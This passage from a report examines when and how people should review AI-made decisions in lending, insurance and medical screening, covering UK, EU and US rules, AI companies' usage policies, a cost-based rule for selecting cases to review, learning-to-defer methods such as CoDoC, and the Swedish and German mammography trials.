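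A credit-scoring system already on the market on 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if its design changes substantially after that date. COBALT points out that the regulation doesn't define "substantial", so a bank could keep using an older system for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Medical devices might face lighter rules, because the European Commission may reduce the Act's requirements where other product laws already give equivalent protection.

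None of this changes the GDPR, so a lender that waits until December 2027 to think about human review may already be breaking the law.

### American health insurers

In the United States, the clearest review requirements cover refusals to pay for care. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws that apply when an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. Some allow only a licensed health professional to issue a denial. Illinois, for example, requires a "clinical peer" to do so and doesn't let an automated process make the decision alone. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization (approval before treatment) to base their decisions on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time.

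*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that more states have passed laws this year, some requiring human oversight of denials and others limiting the clinical decisions AI can make by itself.

These laws leave many denials uncovered. They mostly concern medical necessity, so an insurer may not need a clinician to decide that a plan excludes a treatment. They also generally don't apply to plans in which the employer pays workers' health costs itself instead of buying insurance, and most workers with health cover from an employer are in such plans. The federal law ERISA governs those plans and would probably override state AI rules. It requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the government hasn't said what that means when AI is involved.

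The US Department of Labor brought a case against a large claims administrator, alleging that it had automatically denied claims in bulk without assessing whether each patient needed the care. The case hints at how much individual attention the law requires, but no court decided the question because the case ended in a settlement, with a fund to compensate patients.

Public programmes have their own rules. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide Medicare cover for older and disabled people, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. An algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances can't make the decision. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, requires its managed care insurers to have "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to refuse a service. The Medicaid rule doesn't mention AI, but software seems unlikely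 to count as an individual. The federal government is also testing AI for some prior authorization decisions in traditional Medicare in a six-state pilot.

The state laws may not last in their current form. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers "cumbersome", and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order alone can't override a state law. The administration has also said states should keep their general consumer protection powers, so it's unclear which claims-review laws would survive even if Congress acted.

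A more basic problem is that most of these laws specify who must decide but not what that person has to do. In KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz criticizes most of the bills he has seen for requiring a person to sign off on the AI's proposal without defining what that involves or setting a clear standard for how much review is enough. A doctor who approves a batch of denials, as patients have accused Cigna's doctors of doing, has signed off just as much as one who spends an hour with the medical record. The ICO's draft is more demanding because it calls for the reviewer to consider the relevant data and understand the system's limitations, but it doesn't set a minimum time either.

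### American banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance covers how banks develop, test, monitor and control their models, but offers little help in deciding who should review a particular loan. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which jointly issued the guidance, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that these systems are too new and are changing too quickly to be included. The guidance therefore covers a statistical credit score but not a language model that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a refusal.

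Even where the guidance applies, it isn't enforceable, and the OCC says examiners won't criticise a bank for not following it. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Other laws still apply to a loan decided by a language model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant the main reasons or tell them how to get them, but it doesn't require a person to review the application.

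### What AI companies require of their customers

A bank or hospital that builds its system on another company's model also has to follow that company's usage policy. These policies are contracts and can be stricter than the law.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance and medicine, without human review. So a British lender that used an OpenAI model to refuse loans automatically could comply with UK law by offering a review on request, and still break its agreement with OpenAI. The policies also prohibit tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional.

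Anthropic's September 2025 policy is more specific about the reviewer. It requires a qualified professional in the field to review outputs used for medical guidance, insurance underwriting and claims, and decisions about loans and creditworthiness before the customer passes them on or finalises the decision. However, these requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses, and it isn't obvious which category includes an insurer's internal claims tool.

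Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 requires less. It forbids automated decisions made without human supervision in fields such as healthcare, finance and insurance if they seriously harm people's rights. Supervision could be looser than reviewing each case, and the policy would presumably allow an automatic approval that harmed nobody.

None of these policies specifies how long a review should take or how accurate the reviewer should be. The AI company may also struggle to tell whether a review took place, since it usually sees its model's inputs and outputs but not what the customer's staff do next.

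### Reviewing only the risky cases

Organisations often want people to review only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. This makes sense if reviewers' time is limited, and it can also prevent mistakes, because reviewers may introduce more errors than they correct when the AI is rarely wrong. But under UK and EU law, a decision is solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it, even if the AI's confidence was high and people reviewed the more difficult cases.

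Suppose a lender's AI recommends approving 700 of 1,000 applications and refusing 300. Its confidence is low for 100 of these recommendations (40 approvals and 60 refusals). The table shows how many decisions would remain solely automated under different review arrangements, assuming every review is meaningful and takes place before the decision is applied.

| Cases a person reviews | Automated refusals | Automated approvals |
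|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Every refusal | 0 | 700 |
| The 100 uncertain cases | 240 | 660 |
| A random 50 (on average) | 285 | 665 |
| None until someone asks | 300 | 700 |

Reviewing the uncertain cases may well catch the most errors per hour, but it leaves 240 people with a refusal that no person has reviewed. Reviewing every refusal takes three times as many reviews and covers the decisions that people are most likely to contest. American claims laws mostly take the second approach. They require a clinician for denials and generally let an insurer approve treatment automatically.

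Automatic approvals aren't necessarily exempt in Britain, though. The ICO's definition of a significant decision isn't limited to unfavourable outcomes, and someone whose loan is approved for a smaller amount or at a higher interest rate may have good reason to object. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all their decisions unless they can accurately separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't.

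When a decision stays automated, the person affected keeps the rights to a human review and an appeal. The ICO's draft also requires the organisation to explain the outcome to them. The explanation must address that person's decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, it might cover the data the system used, the period the data covered and the risk factors the system identified. The ICO also recommends a system that records the key points in each decision, so that the organisation can reconstruct the outcome and explain it. An EU lender needs all these safeguards in broadly similar form, but must first show that one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

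The conflict is sharper in medicine. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read even the lowest-risk mammograms. A screening programme could save much more time by letting the AI clear low-risk images by itself. But those all-clears would probably be solely automated decisions based on health data, to which UK and EU law apply their strictest conditions.

Confidence-based review can still be the best choice. A lender that uses it should tell applicants which decisions a person makes and set aside staff time for people who ask for a review. Random audits are also worth doing because they can reveal errors among the confident decisions, even though those decisions remain automated.

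### Do these rules protect poor systems?

Some researchers think that requiring human review can do more harm than good. Ben Green made the best-known case for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to prevent harm. They can also shift the blame from the agency that bought the system, or the company that sold it, to the employee who approved its output. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

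The lending and mammography experiments support the first step of Green's argument, but the sepsis physicians did much better, so the claim that people can't oversee AI is too broad. Still, none of the rules described above sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch, so a bank could comply on paper even if its reviewers were as ineffective as those in the lending experiment.

The main reply is that a wrongly refused borrower needs someone who can correct the decision now, whatever happens to the system later. Removing the right to review would leave the borrower with fewer ways to challenge the bank's model and wouldn't improve the model. The newer rules also don't rely on the reviewer alone. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and risk management. The ICO asks organisations to monitor what happens when people request a review,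 because frequent reversals may mean the system has a problem.

This reply is convincing for review on request, where the applicant can bring new evidence and has a reason to contest an error. It is weaker for routine review before a decision, where a low reversal rate could mean either that the AI is accurate or that reviewers approve everything.

Green's alternative would require a government agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. A private bank or hospital has no equivalent public process, but it can test its reviewers on cases with known errors before it launches the system, and delay the launch if they miss too many errors.

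## Which cases are worth a reviewer's time?

A case is worth reviewing if the harm from the mistakes a reviewer would probably fix outweighs the harm from the mistakes they would probably introduce, plus the time the review takes. The AI's confidence is only one factor, because an uncertain case can be trivial or so hard that the reviewer would do no better than the AI.

### The selection rule

The break-even formula gives all errors equal weight. To choose individual cases, an organisation also has to estimate the loss from each kind of error. As before, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. Let L be the loss from an uncorrected AI error, M the loss when a reviewer changes a correct output, and c the cost of the reviewer's time.

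Without review, the expected loss on a case is pL. With review, it has three parts:

- the AI errors that the reviewer misses, p(1 − d)L
- the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, (1 − p)fM
- the reviewer's time, c.

Review is worthwhile if these add up to less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves

pdL > (1 − p)fM + c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes plus the time it takes. Solving for p gives the lowest error rate at which review is worthwhile, (fM + c)/(dL + fM).

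Suppose a lender's AI refuses 1,000 loan applications a day. Reviewers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct refusals. A wrong refusal costs £2,000, including the harm to the applicant, while overturning a correct refusal costs £500 in bad debt on average. Each review costs £10. The AI's confidence scores sort the refusals into three groups:

| AI error rate | Refusals a day | Loss prevented per review | Loss caused per review, plus time | Net gain per review |
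|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 700 | £6.00 | £19.95 | −£13.95 |
| 4% | 250 | £48.00 | £19.60 | £28.40 |
| 30% | 50 | £360.00 | £17.00 | £343.00 |

Review is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 1.65%, so the lender should review the 300 refusals in the groups with error rates of 4% and 30%. The AI makes an average of 28.5 errors a day, and the reviewers catch 15 of the 25 in the reviewed groups. Nobody checks the other 700 refusals, which contain an average of 3.5 errors and remain solely automated decisions under UK and EU law.

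The result depends heavily on L. If the lender counted only its own lost income, say £300 per wrong refusal, the threshold would rise to 10.5% and only 50 refusals a day would qualify. The reviewers' workload therefore depends largely on how much weight the lender gives to applicants' losses, and the lender shouldn't leave the choice of L to whoever configures the software.

### When there isn't time for every worthwhile case

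If the reviewers can handle only 180 cases a day, the lender should start with the refusals where review brings the largest net gain. The reviewers would then check all 50 refusals in the 30% group and 130 of the 250 in the 4% group.

| Refusals reviewed | AI errors caught | Correct refusals overturned | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | £57,000 |
| 180 at random | 3.1 | 3.5 | £54,393 |
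| 180 with the largest net gain | 12.1 | 3.2 | £36,158 |
| The 300 above the threshold | 15.0 | 5.5 | £32,750 |
| All 1,000 | 17.1 | 19.4 | £42,515 |

Reviewing only the 180 cases that benefit most from review leads to a smaller total loss than reviewing all 1,000, because most of the other 820 reviews do more harm than good. The loss includes uncorrected errors, false overrides and reviewers' time.

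Each day, the limit of 180 reviews costs the lender £3,408 compared with reviewing all 300 cases. Each extra review would gain the lender £28.40 after paying for the reviewer's time, a figure economists call the shadow price of capacity. The lender can use it to work out what another reviewer would be worth.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general rule for dividing cases among any mix of people and AI systems, each of which handles a fixed share. The best assignment gives each case to the person or system with the highest expected accuracy on it, after subtracting a shadow price that reflects their limited capacity. With one person and one AI, the person gets the cases where their advantage over the AI is largest, up to their limit.

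This ranking assumes that all reviews take equally long. If they don't, the lender should rank cases by net gain per minute. A five-minute review that gains £60 should come before a twenty-minute review that gains £100.

### When the confidence score is wrong

In practice, the lender estimates p from the AI's confidence score. If the score is badly calibrated, the rule selects the wrong cases. Suppose the 700 most confident refusals have an error rate of 3% instead of 0.5%. They would contain 21 errors a day, and each review would gain £16.30. But the lender would review none of them, because it would still estimate their error rate at 0.5%.

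To test calibration, the lender can group past cases with known answers by score, then compare the predicted and actual error rates in each group. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reports values from 1.1% to 4.8% for models that assess possible fraud and describes the models' estimates as reliable.

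However, a low average error can hide a serious problem. If the 700 confident refusals were off by 2.5 percentage points and the other scores were perfect, the expected calibration error would be only 1.75%, yet the lender would be making the wrong choice about whether to review 70% of its cases. The accuracy of the scores matters most near the review threshold.

The confident group needs a large sample because its errors are rare. If the lender checked 180 of these refusals at random and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below the 1.65% threshold. But even if the true rate were 0.5%, a sample of 180 would contain at least one error about 60% of the time, so the lender would usually need to check several hundred.

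Loan refusals are especially hard to check, because a lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses using a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but that model makes errors too. The lender could instead ask experienced loan officers to judge a sample of refused applications without seeing the AI's answer, or lend to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. Lending tests the refusals more directly, but it costs money and can leave people with debts they can't afford.

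A model that is well calibrated on past cases may still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. A lender's model trained mostly on salaried employees may make a wrong prediction with high confidence about someone with irregular freelance income. A test on randomly chosen past cases won't reveal this, because those cases resemble the training data. The lender should leave a group out of training, such as one type of applicant or the most recent six months, and then check the model's errors and calibration on that group. A hospital can do the same by leaving out all cases from one scanner or site.

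Wu, Kher and Smyth ran an experiment of this kind with medical images. They trained two simple classifiers, each on images from a different hospital, and tested them on images from a third. Each classifier was better on some of the new images. When the two shared the work equally, a system that learned their strengths as it went along had an error rate of about 23%, compared with 16% for a version that could study all the test images in advance. Much of that gap arose because the first system was still learning which classifier to use for which images. A hospital should expect similar extra errors in the first weeks after installing a system.

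Some systems also give each case a novelty score, which measures how much it differs from the training data. The organisation can test this score on the same held-out group. The score should flag many of the unfamiliar cases, and the AI should make more errors on flagged cases than on the rest. Until the organisation has enough results to estimate p for unusual cases, it is a sensible precaution to send them to a person, however confident the AI is.

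### Confidence, stakes, adverse outcomes and disagreement

Many organisations will want something simpler than the full rule. They could review the cases with the lowest confidence, the highest stakes or an adverse outcome, or those where two models disagree.

Confidence scores are easy to use, but their quality varies a lot between AI systems. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To bring the combined accuracy of AI and reviewers to 76%, people would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. This is probably because Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An organisation choosing between systems should therefore compare both their accuracy and how much review they need.

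Chatrath and colleagues chose the cheapest review policy on one set of cases and then tested it, unchanged, on another. The second test matters because a threshold can fit the first set by luck.

Selecting cases by the model's confidence can also treat groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a model tends to be less certain about groups that are rare in its training data. People working without AI then make more of the decisions about those groups. This may help the groups if the reviewers are good and harm them if the reviewers are biased or rushed. An organisation should compare error rates after review across groups, because the overall rate could improve while one group's gets worse.

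Selecting by stakes makes sense for rare but very costly errors, provided the reviewer is likely to improve the decision. In the loan example, reviewing a refusal with a 0.5% error rate becomes worthwhile if a wrong refusal would cost more than £6,650. This assumes that a false override still costs £500, but a larger loan would probably mean a larger bad debt. If the cost of a false override (M) were always a quarter of the cost of a wrong refusal (L), as in the example, reviewing a refusal with a 0.5% error rate would never be worthwhile, whatever the size of the loan.

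Reviewing every adverse decision means reviewing all 1,000 refusals. Compared with reviewing the 300 cases the rule selects, this catches about 2 more errors a day, overturns about 14 more correct refusals and costs £9,765 more. It does ensure that a person looks at every refusal, which some laws and AI companies' policies require. It misses errors in the applicant's favour, such as approving a loan that someone can't afford.

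Disagreement between two models can be used to choose cases for review without a confidence score. Suppose each model gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 9.5% of cases, and each model is wrong in half of those. When they agree, they are wrong only 0.28% of the time, so reviewers can concentrate on the disagreements.

But two models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. If half of each model's errors were shared, the models would disagree on 5% of cases and be wrong in 2.6% of the cases where they agreed. That is above the 1.65% threshold in the loan example, so reviewing only the disagreements would no longer be enough. An organisation should measure how often both models are wrong together before relying on this method.

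A person and an AI may share fewer errors than two similar models do. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a study of eye photographs in which an AI replaced one of two human readers and an arbitrator settled disagreements. Replacing the reader greatly reduced human reading, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some of the settings tested. A person must still read every image, so this approach saves less time than comparing two models.

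### Learning where people do better

The loan example used the same catch rate for every case, but cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. Suppose reviewers caught only 10% of the errors in the 30% group and wrongly overturned 20% of the group's correct refusals. Each review would prevent £60 of losses and cost £80, so the AI's least certain cases would not be worth reviewing.

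Learning to defer is a way of training a system to predict who will do better on each case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard version. It has a classifier, h, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, r, which decides whether to pass the case to a person. If x is the information about the case, y the correct answer and m the person's answer, training tries to minimise the average of

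(1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y]

Here r(x) is 0 if the AI decides and 1 if the person does. The symbol 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula therefore counts the AI's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the rest.

The best possible rejector defers to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the AI to be right. This is the simpler break-even rule for a reviewer who judges each case afresh, so it leaves out the reviewer's time and treats all errors as equally bad.

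This error count is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. A common solution is to treat "defer" as an extra answer with its own score. Training raises that score on cases the person got right. The trained system then defers whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every ordinary answer.

Some methods train the classifier and rejector together, so the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues argue against this for practical use. If a reviewer is ill and the AI has to handle cases it would normally defer, it will perform worst on those cases.

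### CoDoC

The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which researchers from Google and elsewhere described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). It is designed to work with an existing diagnostic AI that a hospital can't modify. Based only on the AI's confidence score for an image, CoDoC either accepts the AI's answer or passes the image to clinicians, who read it as usual, without AI.

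To train CoDoC, a hospital needs the AI's score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' conclusion for each past case. CoDoC uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians do better at each score, and it refers cases to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. A setting controls the trade-off between finding disease and avoiding false alarms.

Serious diseases are rare, so even a large set of records contains few useful examples. The main British training set had 12,169 mammograms but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many cut-offs can fit the records equally well, and there is no good way to choose between them. CoDoC smooths its estimates across nearby scores, so the choice depends less on a handful of patients.

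The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England. The normal process, double reading with a third opinion if necessary, found 67.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of women without cancer. When CoDoC could defer to the same process, the figures rose to 68.3% and 96.9%, and clinicians' workload fell by 66%. The AI alone did worse on both measures, at 64.9% and 93.9%.

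In further tests with five commercial AI systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, CoDoC helped with only three, reducing false alarms by 5–15% without missing more disease. For the other two, the researchers showed that no way of deferring by confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before buying anything.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for measuring liver scarring, which reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7–92.0%. The radiologists were better than the model at recognising cirrhosis, the advanced stage, but worse at recognising early scarring.

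These results come from calculations that combine past answers. Google DeepMind (2023) called the CoDoC test a "hypothetical medical setting". No clinician received a case that CoDoC had deferred, so the calculation assumes that clinicians would have decided deferred cases the same way they originally did.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians treating breathing failure in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. For some conditions, the AI withheld its prediction and the clinician was told that it was deferring to them. The withheld predictions were usually wrong.

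For those conditions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the AI's bad predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who knew the AI had deferred left significantly more conditions untreated than they did with no AI. Perhaps some took the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though the instructions said it wasn't one. An organisation should therefore measure catch rates on cases its system has deferred, since rates from ordinary work may be too high.

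### When each reviewer has a limit

Most organisations have several reviewers with different strengths, and can't send every difficult case to the best one. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about alert A and a 90% chance on alert B, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Each has time for one alert. If Ana takes A, where she's strongest, Ben gets B and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If they swap, they make 1.80. Finding the best assignment therefore requires considering all the cases and reviewers together.

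Alves and colleagues developed a method for dividing fraud alerts among analysts and an AI. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A scheduling program then assigns each batch of alerts. It tries to maximise the number of correct decisions, giving more weight to avoiding costlier errors, without exceeding the number of alerts each analyst can review. Changing these limits from day to day doesn't require retraining the models.

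They tested the method on artificial applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, using nine simulated analysts and six combinations of alert volume and error costs. The table shows the results for one combination, where a cost of 1 is the cost of one missed fraud.

| How alerts were assigned | Cost of errors per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| AI decides every alert | 4.58 |
| At random among analysts and AI | 4.00 |
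| To the best-scoring analyst or AI with capacity left | 3.63 |
| All alerts in a batch assigned together | 3.40 |

On average, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. It worked less well when false alarms cost much less than missed fraud. In those tests, the model's predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance, and in one test the method was no better than random assignment.

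The 8.4% figure isn't a forecast for a bank, because the analysts were simulated. Alves (2023) built the dataset in *FiFAR* with 50 simulated fraud analysts because no public dataset of this kind existed for fraud detection. Unlike real analysts, simulated ones don't get tired. Mou and colleagues address fatigue with a system that tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and defers to that person less when their accuracy falls, but they also tested it with simulated experts.

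Assigning cases by skill can also make good reviewers look bad. If the best analyst gets the hardest alerts, they may score lower on accuracy than a colleague with easier ones. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly assigned cases so that managers can compare their accuracy fairly.

### Which cases get deferred

Deferral changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the system deferred 10% of all X-rays, it deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

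That may be what a hospital wants, since missing a collapsed lung is dangerous. But it also gives reviewers an unusual set of cases, which could affect their judgement. To test this, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each type, while in the other two groups 90% of the images were of one type.

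People were worse at recognising whichever type of galaxy was more common. They correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies when the mix was equal, but 62% when most were smooth and 79% when few were. This differs from the usual finding in screening, where people tend to miss the rare item. The researchers suspect that after giving the same answer many times in a row, participants began to doubt themselves and switched when they shouldn't have. Their analysis of the participants' switches supports this explanation but isn't conclusive.

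The galaxy experiment was more extreme than the X-ray results. If 3% of all X-rays showed a collapsed lung, between 11% and 15% of the deferred ones would, so most of the lungs reviewers saw would still not be collapsed. Radiologists also have training and experience that the experiment's participants lacked. Even so, telling reviewers that deferred cases aren't a typical sample, as the researchers suggest, takes almost no effort.

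Deferring cases to a person also creates a privacy risk. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could reveal demographic information about applicants. For example, if a lender deferred recent immigrants' applications far more often than others, anyone who could see which applications were deferred could make a good guess about which applicants were recent immigrants.

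### The missing records

Learning to defer requires records of people's decisions, and most organisations don't have enough. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that standard training with several experts requires every expert's answer to every training case. A team of nine analysts would have to make 90,000 decisions to cover 10,000 cases, while normal work might produce only 10,000.

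Newer methods need fewer expert answers. DeSalvo and colleagues' method chooses which expert to ask about each case, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the answers. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is what a fraud department would normally have. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes deferring cases to experts without training a new model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that lists the answers still plausible for a case.

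Even with a decision on file for every case, some problems remain. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method doesn't account for experts whose behaviour changes or who aren't always available. Old records may also contain decisions that reviewers made after seeing the AI's answer, which are little evidence of how they would do without it. If reviewers received only difficult cases, the records can't show how they would handle easy ones.

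An organisation that starts with few records can use the selection rule with rough estimates of d and f, and also send each reviewer a small random share of cases. It should record the AI's score, the reviewer's decision, whether the reviewer saw the AI's answer first and, where possible, the eventual outcome. If the records later show that reviewers are much better on some kinds of case than others, learning to defer may be worth the extra effort.

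## What happened when AI sorted real cases for review?

In breast screening, radiologists found more cancers with much less reading when an AI score determined how many of them looked at each mammogram. The evidence from other fields is weaker. Utah is testing a similar approach on repeat prescriptions but has published only early results, and little is public about how banks handle fraud and money-laundering alerts.

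### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening, where the risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

Lång and colleagues reported interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Nobody timed the readings, but at 50 an hour the reduction would save one radiologist about 4.6 months of work.

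The score separated the women well:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the detected cancers. The software failed to score another 306 examinations, which went to ordinary double reading. Any system that sorts cases needs a fallback for those it can't score.

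The software also flagged 490 women's examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall all of these women except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189. Of those, 136 had cancer, more than half of all the cancers found in the AI group. So the radiologists were willing to overrule the software, but the interim results can't show how many cancers they missed among the other 301 women.

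The final results came out in January 2026. Screening detected 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group (a sensitivity of 80.5%) and 262 of the 355 in the control group (73.8%), according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, the ones that appear between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 12% fewer per woman screened. This difference could easily be due to chance, since Gommers and colleagues calculate that the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. This is still useful, because most women in the AI group had their scans read by one radiologist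 instead of two.

The rise in detection is hard to interpret. The groups were chosen at random and almost the same size, so they probably had about the same number of cancers. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings in that group. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused harm. In the interim results, the AI group had 60 "in situ" cancers, an early form that may never spread, compared with 38 in the control group. All of these cancers count toward sensitivity, even if some of the women didn't benefit from treatment.

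The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers. For example, 43 were of a more aggressive subtype, compared with 59 in the control group. The researchers did not test whether chance could explain these differences.

The trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and the marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues showed the scores because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a case was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. A hospital that copied the sorting but hid the scores might get different results.

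The radiologists were also fairly experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read examinations alone. All 16 radiologists worked at one clinic and used one type of scanner and one AI system.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains in Denmark. After the country's screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by 33.5%. These figures compare the programme before and after AI, so other changes during the same period could have contributed.

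### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM, the German study described earlier, used AI at both ends of the risk scale. The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal and warned radiologists when they had dismissed one of the most suspicious 1.5%. Every examination still had two readers, so the AI affected how closely they looked but not the number of readers.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the warnings that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong because the second radiologist might have spotted some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations the AI had tagged as normal.

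Radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings they saw. Some of the women whose warnings they rejected may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed twice, while others were spared an unnecessary recall. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out which women had cancer.

The comparison with ordinary screening is less reliable than in Sweden because radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before opening an examination. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI software, which had a tab for going through them quickly, and then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had better tools for examining suspicious images and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues who didn't use the AI. As a result, the control group had disproportionately many difficult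 cases.

The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on who the two radiologists were and whether the examination had a normal tag. After this correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Several alternative analyses supported the finding on detection, but the claim that AI didn't increase recalls depends heavily on the correction.

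A bank or hospital could easily have the same problem. If reviewers can see the AI's score before they choose cases, they may pick the easy ones, which would make it misleading to compare their results with other reviewers' results.

### What if nobody reads the low-risk scans?

In the Swedish trial, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. If the AI alone had cleared these women, it would have saved roughly two-thirds of the remaining reading work and missed 2.5% of the detected cancers. Under the selection rule in the previous section, reading these scans is worthwhile only if six earlier diagnoses are worth more than the radiologists' time plus the harm from any unnecessary recalls.

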